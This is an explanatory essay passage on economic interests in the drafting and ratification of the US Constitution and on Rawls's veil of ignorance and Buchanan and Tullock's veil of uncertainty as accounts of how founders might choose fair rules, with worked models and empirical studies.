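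Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each slave a delegate owns lowers z by 0.01 on a motion to strengthen the national government. For a delegate otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, the marginal effect is −0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or a drop of a quarter of a percentage point per slave. Owning 50 slaves would lower his probability of voting yes from 50 percent to about 38 percent. The effect would be smaller for a delegate otherwise 90 percent likely to vote yes, whose probability would fall to about 84 or 85 percent if he owned 50 slaves.

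If each $1,000 of public securities raises z by 0.05, securities worth $10,000 would raise the evenly balanced delegate's probability from 50 to about 62 percent. A planter with both 50 slaves and $10,000 of securities would be back at 50 percent. Someone who only counted how security holders voted might conclude from such planters that securities had no influence, when slaveholding had cancelled it out. Regression can separate the two effects, which is its main advantage over McDonald's comparisons.

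### Slaveholding and the strength of the national government

In one of the clearest results, McGuire and Ohsfeldt (1986), in *An Economic Model of Voting Behavior over Specific Issues at the Constitutional Convention of 1787*, found that delegates who owned slaves or represented slaveowning constituents were more likely to oppose measures that strengthened the national government. Southern planters had reason to be wary of such a government, because a northern majority in Congress might tax their exports or pass laws that raised their shipping costs. They grew tobacco, rice and indigo for export, and exports per white person were at least three times as high in the South as in the other regions.

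This result supports an economic interpretation of the Constitution but fits Beard's version poorly. He counted slaves as personal property and listed 15 slaveowning delegates among the men with an interest in the new system. He recognized that merchants had made large concessions to planters in return for power over commerce, but his division into two opposing classes does not easily account for wealthy men who disagreed about national power because they held different kinds of wealth.

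McGuire extended the analysis in *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003). According to a review published by the Independent Institute, his tables list each delegate's vote beside the model's predicted probability that he would vote yes. Readers can therefore check where the model is right and where it is wrong. McGuire found that holdings of slaves and debt were related to votes, and that economic interests had more influence on specific clauses than on the general design of the government.

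These results call for some caution because the Convention was so small and because there are so many estimates. Testing ten characteristics against 16 votes produces 160 estimates, and about eight would pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by chance even if no interest had any influence. A pattern across related votes, such as the one for slaveholding, is therefore better evidence than a striking result on a single clause.

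### Which results survived

The economist Jac Heckelman and the political scientist Keith Dougherty tested how far the early findings depended on the 16 votes and how researchers had coded them. In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited* (2007), they removed delegates who had not been present, inferred the votes again from the original records, and tried different subsets of the roll calls. They also rebuilt the measures of constituents' interests to account for districts within states. Personal interests still mattered after these changes, but constituents' interests mattered less than earlier studies had claimed.

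*A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (Heckelman and Dougherty 2013) uses more than 600 roll calls to place the delegates along a single line. Delegates who usually voted together are close to each other, and those who usually disagreed are far apart. The paper then examines which characteristics explain these positions. According to a 2011 summary of the work, reproduced in Blackman's *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention to Predict the Votes*, the line mainly reflected how nationalist the delegates were. Their positions were related to their political experience, their ownership of slaves and private bank securities, and how far their states had complied with Congress's requests for money.

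Slaveholding thus still appeared as an influence when a different method was applied to a much larger set of votes. Public securities, which were central to Beard's case, are not on that list of influences. However, a single position summarizes hundreds of votes, so it could hide an effect on the few motions that directly concerned the public debt.

Even the effect of slaveholding varied with the question being voted on. Personal interest and religious background, as well as state interests, influenced delegates' votes on how to count slaves in apportioning seats. In votes on regulating the slave trade, state interests had a significant effect only within particular regions. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina gave one reason in the debates when he said that Virginia had more slaves than it wanted and that their value would rise if imports stopped, whereas South Carolina and Georgia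 wanted to keep buying. Slaveowners in different states therefore had opposite interests on this question.

A strong interest could determine how a delegate voted and still have no effect on the Constitution's text if too few other delegates shared it. In *The Power of the Lower South*, Dougherty and Bakker (2014) find that delegates from the southernmost states succeeded more often when their interests were close to the mainstream, contrary to the common belief that they got their way as extremists.

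### The ratifying conventions

Beard also argued that the fight over ratification set substantial personalty interests against small farmers and debtors. He estimated that no more than one-sixth of adult men voted for ratification and that about three-quarters did not vote, either from indifference or because property qualifications excluded them.

Much of Beard's evidence about motives came from people taking part in the fight over ratification. In South Carolina, for example, David Ramsay supported the Constitution and told readers to look closely at its opponents' circumstances, because some might be debtors hoping to cheat their creditors. Such remarks show that people at the time saw an economic conflict, but they are weak evidence of what the opponents wanted. Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia ratified unanimously, which a conflict between two economic classes does not easily explain.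 Beard thought Georgians had little time to argue about the Constitution because they were preparing for war with Native Americans.

Ratification is easier to test statistically than the Philadelphia convention because the state conventions recorded individual votes and had many more members. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that merchants and holders of securities were more likely to support ratification, while debtors and slaveowners were more likely to oppose it. These results are closer to Beard's division than those for Philadelphia. In a summary reprinted in *Economic Interests and the Drafting of the US Constitution* (2011), McGuire concludes that economic interests were important at both stages, alongside other interests at the state conventions.

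The two sets of votes are evidence of different things, however. Delegates at Philadelphia could support one clause and oppose the next, while delegates to the state conventions had to accept or reject the whole document, even if they proposed amendments. A merchant might vote to ratify because he wanted the commerce clause, despite disliking much of the rest.

### A delegate's own interest and his state's

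Regression can show that interests shifted votes on particular clauses, but not that they explain the whole Constitution. It compares delegates with one another, so it misses anything they all had in common. Nearly all of them accepted that the country needed a stronger government than the Articles provided. Elster notes that many people in 1787 believed the states were damaging the economy by printing paper money and cancelling debts, although the economy was prosperous. A delegate who believed this might vote to ban paper money even if he had lent no money himself.

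A delegate's interests are also hard to separate from those of the people he represented. State legislatures chose the delegates, and states with many slaveowners tended to send slaveowners. A regression can distinguish the two influences only through delegates whose interests differed from their constituents', and there were few of them among the 55. A finding that personal slaveholding predicts votes may therefore partly reflect loyalty to slaveowning constituents whose interests the available data measure badly.

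Delegates' private interests are hard to separate from their other motives, as the cases of Hugh Williamson and Richard Dobbs Spaight of North Carolina show. Williamson told Madison that he did not believe private interests had biased his opinions, but that an efficient federal government was bound to raise the value of his western land. Spaight owned 71 slaves. With William Blount, the two men wrote to their governor that under the Constitution a direct tax would count only three of every five slaves, and that owners would have a better chance of recovering slaves who escaped. Both provisions benefited Spaight personally, but a delegate who owned no slaves could have written the same letter if he was conscientiously representing North Carolina's slaveowners. Spaight would not have been impartial whether he was serving himself or them, since either motive left out the interests of the people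 he enslaved.

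## Rawls's veil of ignorance

Spaight knew that he owned slaves when he judged the Constitution, and Gerry knew that he lived in an Atlantic state when he proposed limiting the number of western states. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) described a thought experiment, not a procedure for real assemblies, in which people choose principles without knowing such facts about themselves.

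### The original position

Rawls imagines a situation, the original position, in which a group of people he calls the parties must agree, once and for all, on principles of justice for their society's constitution and its main economic and social institutions. All have the same right to make proposals and give reasons. A veil of ignorance hides any fact that would let them tailor the principles to their own case. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999) sets out what the parties know and do not know.

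| Subject | What the parties know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | They will want liberties, opportunities, income and self-respect, whatever their aims | Their class, wealth, talents, values, religion and attitude to risk |
| Their society | Resources are moderately scarce and people's aims conflict | How rich it is, how it is governed and which generation they belong to |
| The world in general | The general facts of politics, economics and psychology | Nothing relevant is hidden |

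Each party tries to do as well as possible for himself and for the people and causes he cares about, so the parties' impartiality comes from the veil rather than their motives. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would propose the opposite. Behind the veil, neither knows whether he is rich or poor, so neither has a reason to prefer either principle.

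The parties also cannot bargain. The small states' threat to walk out worked at Philadelphia, but a party in the original position could not use such a threat because it would not know which principles favored it. The parties all have the same information and reason in the same way, so any argument that convinces one of them will convince the others.

Rawls admits that the veil fails in one case. The parties know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for their descendants, a temptation that real constitution-makers also face. He therefore requires them to choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed.

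Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The first principle takes priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for higher incomes.

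### Maximin or the average?

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar restriction on information in 1953 but derived a different principle from it. Suppose you must choose between three societies of two people each, without knowing which person you will be.

| Society | Incomes | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 20 and 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 30 and 35 | 30 | 32.5 |

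Rawls's parties follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, so they pick society C. Harsanyi's rule is to choose the option with the highest average well-being, which is society A if income is a fair measure of well-being.

Harsanyi reasoned that people with no evidence about which position they will occupy should treat every position as equally likely. In a society of n people whose levels of well-being are u₁ to uₙ, a person's expected well-being is then

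(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is the same as the society's average. In society A it is half of 10 plus half of 90, or 50. A rational person who wants to do as well as possible will therefore choose the society with the highest average.

The result depends on how much people value extra income. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society B has the highest average well-being. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, society C can have the highest average instead. Rawls accepts that a version of Harsanyi's principle with strong aversion to risk could come close to his own in practice.

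Rawls does not think that maximin is usually a sensible rule. His example is a choice between two gambles, one paying either 0 or n and the other paying either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, a chooser who follows maximin takes the second gamble, giving up a chance of winning 1,000 to guarantee a thousandth of a unit. Rawls argues that the rule makes sense only when three conditions hold to a high degree: the chooser has no reliable way of estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

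Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions. The veil hides every fact on which the parties could base a probability, and he assumes that they would not treat the possible outcomes as equally likely merely because they lacked evidence. They are choosing for their descendants as well as for themselves, and they cannot choose again. His two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, whereas maximizing average well-being might require some people to give up their liberty. His best example is freedom of conscience. People who gambled with their freedom to practise their religion, even with good odds of belonging to the majority, would not be taking their convictions seriously.

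This argument is stronger for liberties than for incomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two. If all three societies in the table protected basic liberties and the lowest income of 10 were enough for a decent life, those two conditions would no longer favour society C. Rawls has other arguments for putting the worst-off first, including that people will more willingly support institutions that do not sacrifice them to benefit those already better off.

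Rawls and Harsanyi also hide different information from the chooser. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone in the society wants and is ignorant only of his own identity. Rawls objects to counting existing desires because unjust institutions may have shaped them. In a racially segregated society, for example, Harsanyi's chooser would have to give weight to the preferences of people who wanted segregation to continue.

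The choosers imagined by Rawls and Harsanyi cannot favour themselves, yet they could write different constitutions. Rawls's chooser would guarantee equal liberties outright, while Harsanyi's would do so only if it raised average well-being. Harsanyi's followers can reply that it nearly always does. Rawls answers that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than depend on an uncertain calculation. Impartiality rules out self-serving constitutions, but it does not settle how founders should weigh a small risk of great harm against a larger benefit to most people.

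### From principles to a constitution

The parties in the original position know too little about their society to design its institutions. Rawls therefore imagines a four-stage sequence in which the veil lifts gradually, an idea suggested to him by the history of the United States Constitution.

| Stage | Decision | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice | General facts about people and societies |
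| Constitutional convention | Powers of government and basic rights | The above, and general facts about their own society |
| Legislature | Laws and economic policies | The full range of general facts, but still nothing about themselves |
| Application | How judges and officials apply the rules and citizens follow them | Everything |

Delegates to the imagined convention know their society's resources, level of economic development and political culture. They know what beliefs and interests its people tend to have and what tactics politicians are likely to use, but they do not know their own social position, talents or values. A delegate choosing an electoral law could therefore know that the country had one large party and several small ones, but not which one he supported. He would have to judge majority voting and proportional representation by their effects on the whole country.

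The convention deals mainly with the first principle. Its constitution must protect liberty of the person, freedom of conscience and thought, and equal political rights. Rawls leaves most economic questions to the legislature because people can usually see when a law violates equal liberties but may reasonably disagree about whether an economic policy helps the worst-off.

Even with these restrictions, the delegates may find several constitutions that satisfy the principles. Rawls regards these as equally just and does not think a theory of justice has to choose between them. He says the sequence is a way of applying principles already chosen, not a description of how real conventions work. Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty, by contrast, concerns real founders.

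### Why should a founder put on the veil?

Rawls says that the agreement in the original position is purely hypothetical. A founder who refuses to follow his principles has therefore broken no promise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement cannot bind anyone.

Real founders also can't forget who they are. In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Adrian Vermeule (2001) observes that decision-makers under real constitutions usually know their own identities and interests. The legal rules he studies instead create uncertainty about who will gain from a decision. A founder can still ask what he would choose without knowing his own identity and interests, but only voluntarily.

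The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance choose fair principles out of self-interest because they do not know which unfair ones would benefit them. A founder who does know can do better for himself by using that knowledge. He will set it aside only if he already thinks it wrong to write rules in his own favour. The veil can therefore help a fair-minded founder work out what fairness requires, but it cannot make a selfish founder want to be fair.

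Rawls replies that the original position was never meant to create new obligations. It brings together conditions on moral argument that people already accept, or would accept after reflection. Most people agree, for instance, that being rich does not by itself make a tax on the rich unjust. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing only from reasons that would still count behind the veil. Its conclusions matter to us because they follow from our own convictions.

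Rawls accepts an uncomfortable consequence of this view. Suppose a slaveholder tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness, and that behind the veil he would have accepted the risk of being a slave. Rawls thinks the slaves would be mistaken to answer that nobody actually took that risk. The same objection would let the slaveholder dismiss Rawls's principles, which also rest on a hypothetical agreement. The slaves should answer instead that people in the original position would reject the principle of average happiness.

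This is a good answer to Dworkin, because an argument can show that a constitution is unjust even if nobody has promised anything. But it does not help with a founder who understands the argument and is unmoved by it. Rawls assumes that people normally have a sense of justice, meaning an effective desire to act on fair terms, and that few people lack one entirely. He also expects just institutions to strengthen this desire in the people who grow up under them. Founders, however, grew up under the institutions they are replacing, and Elster's cases suggest that ordinary people with some sense of justice still write rules that favour their own party.

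Rawls also assumes a rough balance of power. He thinks one of the conditions for questions of justice to arise is that people are similar enough in strength that no one can dominate the rest. Then even a selfish person needs the cooperation of others and has some reason to look for terms they can accept. A founder strong enough to do without their cooperation loses that reason as well.

### Does veil reasoning change what people choose?

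In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups of students to agree on a principle for distributing income. A random draw afterwards assigned each student to an income class, which determined the student's payment. Most groups chose to maximize the average income above a guaranteed floor, and very few chose Rawls's rule of making the lowest income as high as possible. Among the three societies above, a floor of 20 would exclude society A and make B the best choice, although neither maximin nor the simple average of incomes selects B.

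Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tested whether imagining the veil affects later decisions, in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected by a dilemma they would be. They then judged an ordinary version of the same dilemma. People who had done the exercise more often chose the option with the greater total benefit, for example by giving money to a more effective charity. This result is closer to Harsanyi's prediction than to Rawls's. The exercise is closer to what a real founder could do than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, since it relies on imagination instead of real ignorance. But the participants were mostly judging other people's situations and had little at stake themselves.

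In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies of a game about harvesting trees. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and had a personal stake because more trees meant a larger bonus. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. In half of the design, participants chose behind a veil, before learning which field was theirs, while the others already knew their field.

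The table gives odds ratios, so 2.6 in the third column means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The last column covers only participants who later had a selfish reason to switch, and compares their odds of keeping their original choice.

| Study | Participants | Helping the worst-off | Keeping the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
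| 2. Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3. Played as a video game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4. Participants told that the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5. Principles labelled only A and B | 235 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The first study's ratio of 9.3 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two larger studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The fifth study's result suggests that the veil works partly by prompting people to think about fairness, which may be harder when the principles have no descriptions. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice predicted that choice far better than attitude to risk did. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

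To test whether the choices lasted, Weidinger and colleagues assigned participants a new field after the game and asked which principle they would want for another round. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off, benefited from that choice, and then received a good field. Among them, 66 percent of the veil group kept the principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start. Among participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest and then received a poor field, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others kept their principle.

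The difference between 66 and 30 percent does not show that the veil made anyone more committed to fairness. Many people who chose to help the worst-off when they knew they had a poor field were probably helping themselves, so they would switch when they received a good one. The veil group contained fewer people with that motive. The later round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

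Participants could choose between only two principles, and neither was the one Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred, which maximizes the average while guaranteeing a floor. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that how to run a fair process for choosing the values of AI systems was "still left open". Their experiment worked because they controlled when participants learned their positions, whereas founders usually know theirs before they begin. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, while founders may have their careers, property or freedom at stake.

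## Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that founders could agree on fair rules even if they were selfish and knew exactly who they were. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they pointed out that people who choose a lasting rule usually cannot tell how it will affect them years later. According to the economist Bryan Caplan in *Magna Carta Club*, Buchanan's standard example is accident law. Even if you know a great deal about yourself, you do not know whether you will cause an accident or suffer one. You therefore have a selfish reason to want a liability rule that treats both sides reasonably, and so does almost everyone else.

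Buchanan and Tullock did not use the word "veil" in 1962. Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan wrote of a "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), where they compared it with Rawls's veil of ignorance.

### How uncertainty could produce agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the sixth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock ask how a selfish person would choose the voting rule for a group's later decisions. The danger that others will make decisions that harm him shrinks as more people must consent. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and both rise steeply near unanimity because each person can then hold out for a better deal. He prefers the rule that minimizes the combined burden of expected harm and bargaining. The hypothetical figures below are for a group of 100.

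| Votes needed | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 67 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

In this case he would choose a two-thirds rule. If the group could confiscate his property, the expected harm might be 200 under the 51-vote rule and 150 under the 67-vote rule, and he would insist on unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock see a bare majority as just one of many possible thresholds.

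People will agree on a threshold only if their estimates of harm are similar. Majority rule threatens a member of a permanent minority far more than someone who expects to be in the majority on every issue. Buchanan and Tullock assume that nobody can predict which side they will be on, so everyone expects to win sometimes and lose sometimes. They compare founders to players discussing the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. No player knows which rule will help them in a particular hand, so they all want rules that make a good game for the average player.

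They then consider when a selfish founder would support a partisan rule instead. He would have to foresee some of the issues that will arise and how a generally efficient rule would settle them. A different rule would have to give him better results on those issues, and he would have to gain more on them than he lost on all the others. Finally, everyone else would have to accept the rule. Buchanan and Tullock concede that founders may often have the necessary foresight about particular issues. They argue instead that a founder would find it hard to be sure of a net gain and would need general agreement.

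Uncertainty about whether a rule will bring him a net gain does little to restrain a founder who can make himself ruler. He does not need to foresee any particular issue to know that he would rather decide it himself. Buchanan and Tullock mention this possibility in a parenthesis and exclude it by requiring everyone's consent. They assume unanimity at the constitutional stage because any other voting rule would raise the question of who had chosen that rule, and so on without end. Real assemblies usually adopt constitutions by simple majority, so a group that expects to stay in the majority can write a partisan rule without persuading anyone else.

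### Generality, durability and turnover

Brennan and Buchanan give two reasons why people find it harder to identify their interests when they choose rules than when they make ordinary political decisions. The first is that rules are general. A dairy farmer will oppose a cut in milk subsidies because he knows what it will cost him. He might still support a rule against political interference with any price, since he would lose his subsidy but pay less for other subsidized goods, and he can't easily calculate whether he would gain or lose overall. The second is that rules are durable. A requirement to balance the budget means little if it applies for a single year, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is to predict who will want to borrow.

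Neither reason is enough unless people's positions can change. If one group will always govern, a longer-lasting rule only prolongs that group's advantage. Buchanan and Tullock accept this, writing that members of a dominant group who think only of their economic interests "would never rationally choose" rules that give weaker groups an equal part in government. They say their theory therefore has little relevance to a society split by class, race or religion into predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when the constitution is written. Bulgaria in 1990 and 1991, where ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting, comes close to that description. Buchanan and Tullock add that the theory can still apply to a society with very diverse groups, as long as people can move between them.

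A delegate choosing an electoral law behind Rawls's veil does not know which party he supports. Behind the veil of uncertainty, he knows that his party is large but not whether it will still be large in thirty years. Rawls's delegate has to imagine his ignorance, whereas this delegate really is uncertain and needs no moral reason to take that uncertainty into account. But a delegate whose party has won every election for fifty years is much less uncertain than one whose party was founded last spring, and he has less reason to compromise.

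Buchanan and Tullock's founder maximizes his expected benefit over a long series of decisions, which makes him similar to Harsanyi's chooser. Brennan and Buchanan put more weight on avoiding disaster. They imagine a rule under which the community picks one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but almost everyone would reject the rule because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

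### How sure of power must a founder be?

A simple model shows how much uncertainty the argument needs. Suppose that under one constitution the ruler receives 90 and everyone else receives 10, while under another everyone receives 50. A founder believes that he has a probability p of becoming the ruler. If u(x) is the value he places on receiving x, he prefers to share when

u(50) > p × u(90) + (1 − p) × u(10)

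If his utility is linear, each extra unit is worth the same to him. The right-hand side is then 10 + 80p, which is less than 50 whenever p is below 50 percent. If his utility is logarithmic, every doubling of income is worth the same to him. Going from 10 to 50 therefore matters much more to him than going from 50 to 90, and he prefers to share as long as p is below ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 percent.

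If the losers receive 0.001 instead of 10, the logarithmic threshold rises to ln 50,000 / ln 90,000, or about 95 percent.

| How the founder values income | Threshold if losers get 10 | Threshold if losers get 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 56% |
| Logarithmic | 73% | 95% |

A founder does not have to be completely uncertain about his position to choose sharing. With logarithmic utility, he would still share if he had a 70 percent chance of ruling. With ten founders who have equal chances, the case for sharing is overwhelming even with linear utility, since each expects only 18 under the ruler's constitution.

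Each step depends on assumptions, however. The linear calculation treats the founder as indifferent to risk and interested only in his own income. If he also enjoys power, or wants to impose his religion, ruling is worth more to him than 90 and the threshold falls. The logarithmic calculation assumes a particular kind of aversion to risk, and its figure of 95 percent depends on the logarithm falling without limit near zero, which makes an income of 0.001 count as a catastrophe. A founder who expected to live comfortably in exile after losing would not consider losing so bad. Aversion to risk also can't make sharing attractive to a founder who is certain to rule, because he would get 90 by ruling and only 50 by sharing.

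The founder's estimate of p may also be wrong. Only one person can rule, so if the founders agree about the odds, at most one of them can have a better than even chance. But several overconfident founders may each believe that their own chance is better than even. And if the "ruler" is a party, most members of the assembly may belong to it and have the same good prospects. They could then outvote everyone who wants to share. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let a single confident founder block the fair constitution.

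The same model can represent a constitution that lasts for ten terms of office, with power changing hands between them. With linear utility, a founder prefers to share if he expects to hold power for fewer than five terms; with logarithmic utility, the threshold is seven or fewer. This assumes that he cares as much about the tenth term as about the first. If he discounts the future, the early terms, which he can predict best, matter more.

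### Posterity at Philadelphia

Some delegates at Philadelphia used a version of this argument, asking their colleagues to think about their descendants. Vermeule treats such appeals as an intermediate case between Rawls's veil and ordinary uncertainty about the effects of a rule. A founder knows who he is but cannot know which class or region his distant descendants will belong to, so he does not know whom to favour.

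George Mason made the argument about class on 31 May 1787, while the delegates debated whether the people should elect the House of Representatives. According to Madison's notes, he said he was surprised that the rich cared so little about the rights of other classes, since a few years would certainly "distribute their posterity throughout the lowest classes". He concluded that every selfish motive and family attachment should lead them to protect the lowest citizens as carefully as the highest. Six states voted for popular election, two voted against, and two were divided.

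Gouverneur Morris applied the argument to the states on 5 July, when he attacked the proposal to give every state an equal vote in the Senate. He said the delegates had little selfish reason to defend their own states, because nobody knew whether he or his children would be living in the same state a year later. The argument did not persuade the small states. On 16 July the Convention adopted the equal vote by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided. Delaware, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland all voted for it.

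Two days before that vote, Roger Sherman remarked that the delegates' grandchildren might live in the west. Elbridge Gerry's motion to limit the power of the new western states failed by five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Sherman's own state, Connecticut, voted for the motion. Virginia, North Carolina and Georgia voted against it, but they had western lands, so present interests could explain their votes as easily as concern for grandchildren could.

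The side that appealed to posterity therefore won two of these three votes, but there is little evidence that the appeals changed anyone's mind. Supporters of popular election had other arguments, including that a government needs the people's confidence. The appeal failed on the Senate, where the small states knew exactly what they stood to lose.

Morris's speeches also show that looking far ahead does not always make a founder impartial. When he opposed votes for people without property, he was thinking about the future, but he was confident that he knew what would happen. Slavery was a more serious limit on the argument. Mason's appeal gave slaveowners no selfish reason to protect the people they enslaved, because a rich planter who could imagine having a poor grandson still had no reason to expect an enslaved one.

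McGuire found that economic interests influenced specific clauses more than the general design of the government. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's theory better, because the effects of a specific clause are easier to predict. But it is not strong support, since delegates may have agreed on the general design because most already wanted a stronger national government.

### Locked-in advantages and failed agreements

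Caplan (Econlib, 2010) accepts that some constitutional rules may fit Buchanan's theory but argues that most are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". The states' equal vote in the US Senate is a clear example. It has lasted more than two centuries, and the small states that demanded it knew from the start that they would benefit.

Caplan proposed to compare the two theories on a document he had never read, Magna Carta, the 1215 charter in which King John of England made concessions to his barons. He would go through it paragraph by paragraph and let readers judge whether he had classified each one fairly. One reader objected that armed barons had extracted the charter from the king, so one would not expect Buchanan's theory of voluntary agreement to describe it. The objection to the choice of document is fair, but it also narrows the range of cases the theory can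 cover, since many constitutions follow wars, coups or threats to walk out. Caplan's claim about "most" rules is hard to settle, because a count of clauses depends on how one classifies them and gives a minor clause the same weight as the provisions for the Senate.

In *Brauchen wir einen Schleier der Unkenntnis?* ("Do we need a veil of ignorance?"), Christian Müller (1999) questions whether uncertainty would produce fair agreement even among people who met all of Buchanan's conditions. In his simple model, the social contract is subject to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone kept it. He shows that people under uncertainty may then choose a discriminatory rule over a fair one, or fail to agree at all.

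A variation on the earlier model shows how this could happen. Ten founders with linear utility and equal chances of ruling each expect 18 under the ruler's constitution. The sharing constitution gives each of them 50 if people obey it, but suppose it may collapse into a conflict that leaves everyone with 5. If the founders think the chance of collapse is above about 71 percent, they will all prefer a ruler, even though none of them knows who it will be. Uncertainty about their own positions removes one obstacle to a fair constitution, but they must also expect others to obey it.

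*When more uncertainty leads to insufficient redistribution* reports an experiment testing a related prediction, that people who know less about their prospects will choose more redistribution. Participants chose a redistribution rule and then decided how much to invest, knowing varying amounts about how productive their own investments would be. Redistribution did not fall as uncertainty rose, but participants chose less than the theory implied under full uncertainty and more under partial uncertainty. Some favoured redistribution and others opposed it at every level of uncertainty, so hiding people's prospects did not make them agree.

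### Measuring uncertainty in sixteen constitutions

In *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (2015), the political scientists Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob tried to detect uncertainty in constitutional texts, treating each constitution as evidence of what its drafters were worried about. They reasoned that drafters can usually expect to keep their wealth and expertise but may lose an election. They therefore expected uncertain drafters to write mostly about political authority, pay particular attention to power over other people, and deny powers more often than they grant them.

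Two trained students divided 16 national constitutions into "power relations", meaning statements that an actor can or cannot do something, or can or cannot make someone else do something. For each statement, they recorded whether the power came from authority, wealth or knowledge, whether it was power over another actor, and whether the text granted or denied it. For example, a clause letting a president dissolve parliament grants power over another actor based on authority. The coders' average agreement scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each constitution contained about 565 power relations on average.

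| Share of power relations | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on authority | 75% | United States, 85% | Switzerland, 62% |
| Power over another actor | 47% | France, 55% | Switzerland, 37% |
| Denying a power | 4% | United States | Cameroon and Canada |

Imbeau and Jacob combined the first two measures into an uncertainty score, the share of power relations that were both based on authority and directed at another actor. The score averaged 36 percent. More democratic countries scored higher once the researchers adjusted for regime age, and older regimes scored lower. Together the two factors accounted for about 35 percent of the variation. Imbeau and Jacob had expected both results, because elections make rulers' futures less certain and long experience of living together makes those futures more certain.

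The score is a doubtful measure of uncertainty. Any constitution is largely about authority, including one written by a dictator who expects to rule for life. Only 4 percent of the power relations denied a power, although Imbeau and Jacob expected uncertain drafters to concentrate on limits. They set this measure aside because it was only weakly related to the others. Democratic constitutions may also describe more ways for one institution to check another, which could raise their scores whatever their drafters expected. A sample of 16 is too small to tell such explanations apart.

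The book's chapter on Germany applies the method to a single text and raises similar doubts. It compares the basic rights section of the West German constitution with the rest of the document. If the measures worked, that section, which protects individuals from the state, should contain more signs of uncertainty. Denials of power were more common there, but only 69 percent of its power relations rested on authority, compared with 80 percent elsewhere. The chapter concludes that none of the measures convincingly indicates uncertainty. Comparing what drafters privately expected to happen to them with the rules they then supported would provide better evidence.

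### Replies from defenders

Defenders of the theory can answer some of these objections. Buchanan and Tullock never claimed that a group sure of its dominance would share power, so self-serving clauses written by such groups do not refute them. Brennan and Buchanan also use agreement as a standard for judging constitutions, asking whether people could have consented to the existing rules, and they accept that most historical states began in conquest. This reply preserves the theory as a standard but leaves it much less useful as a description of founders. Even as a standard, it depends on how far uncertainty makes unanimous consent plausible, which Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* calls an open question.

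An essay on Law & Liberty defends the emphasis on durability. It criticizes Thomas Jefferson's proposal that each generation should write its own constitution, arguing that everyone would then calculate their immediate advantage. People stop "loading the dice", it argues, only when they do not know what their own position will be in the future. West Germany fits this view poorly. Its founders expected their constitution to last only until the country was reunited, and the German chapter in Imbeau and Jacob's book suggests that this may have made compromise easier. Founders find it harder to predict how a lasting rule will affect them, but they also have to live with a bad bargain for longer.

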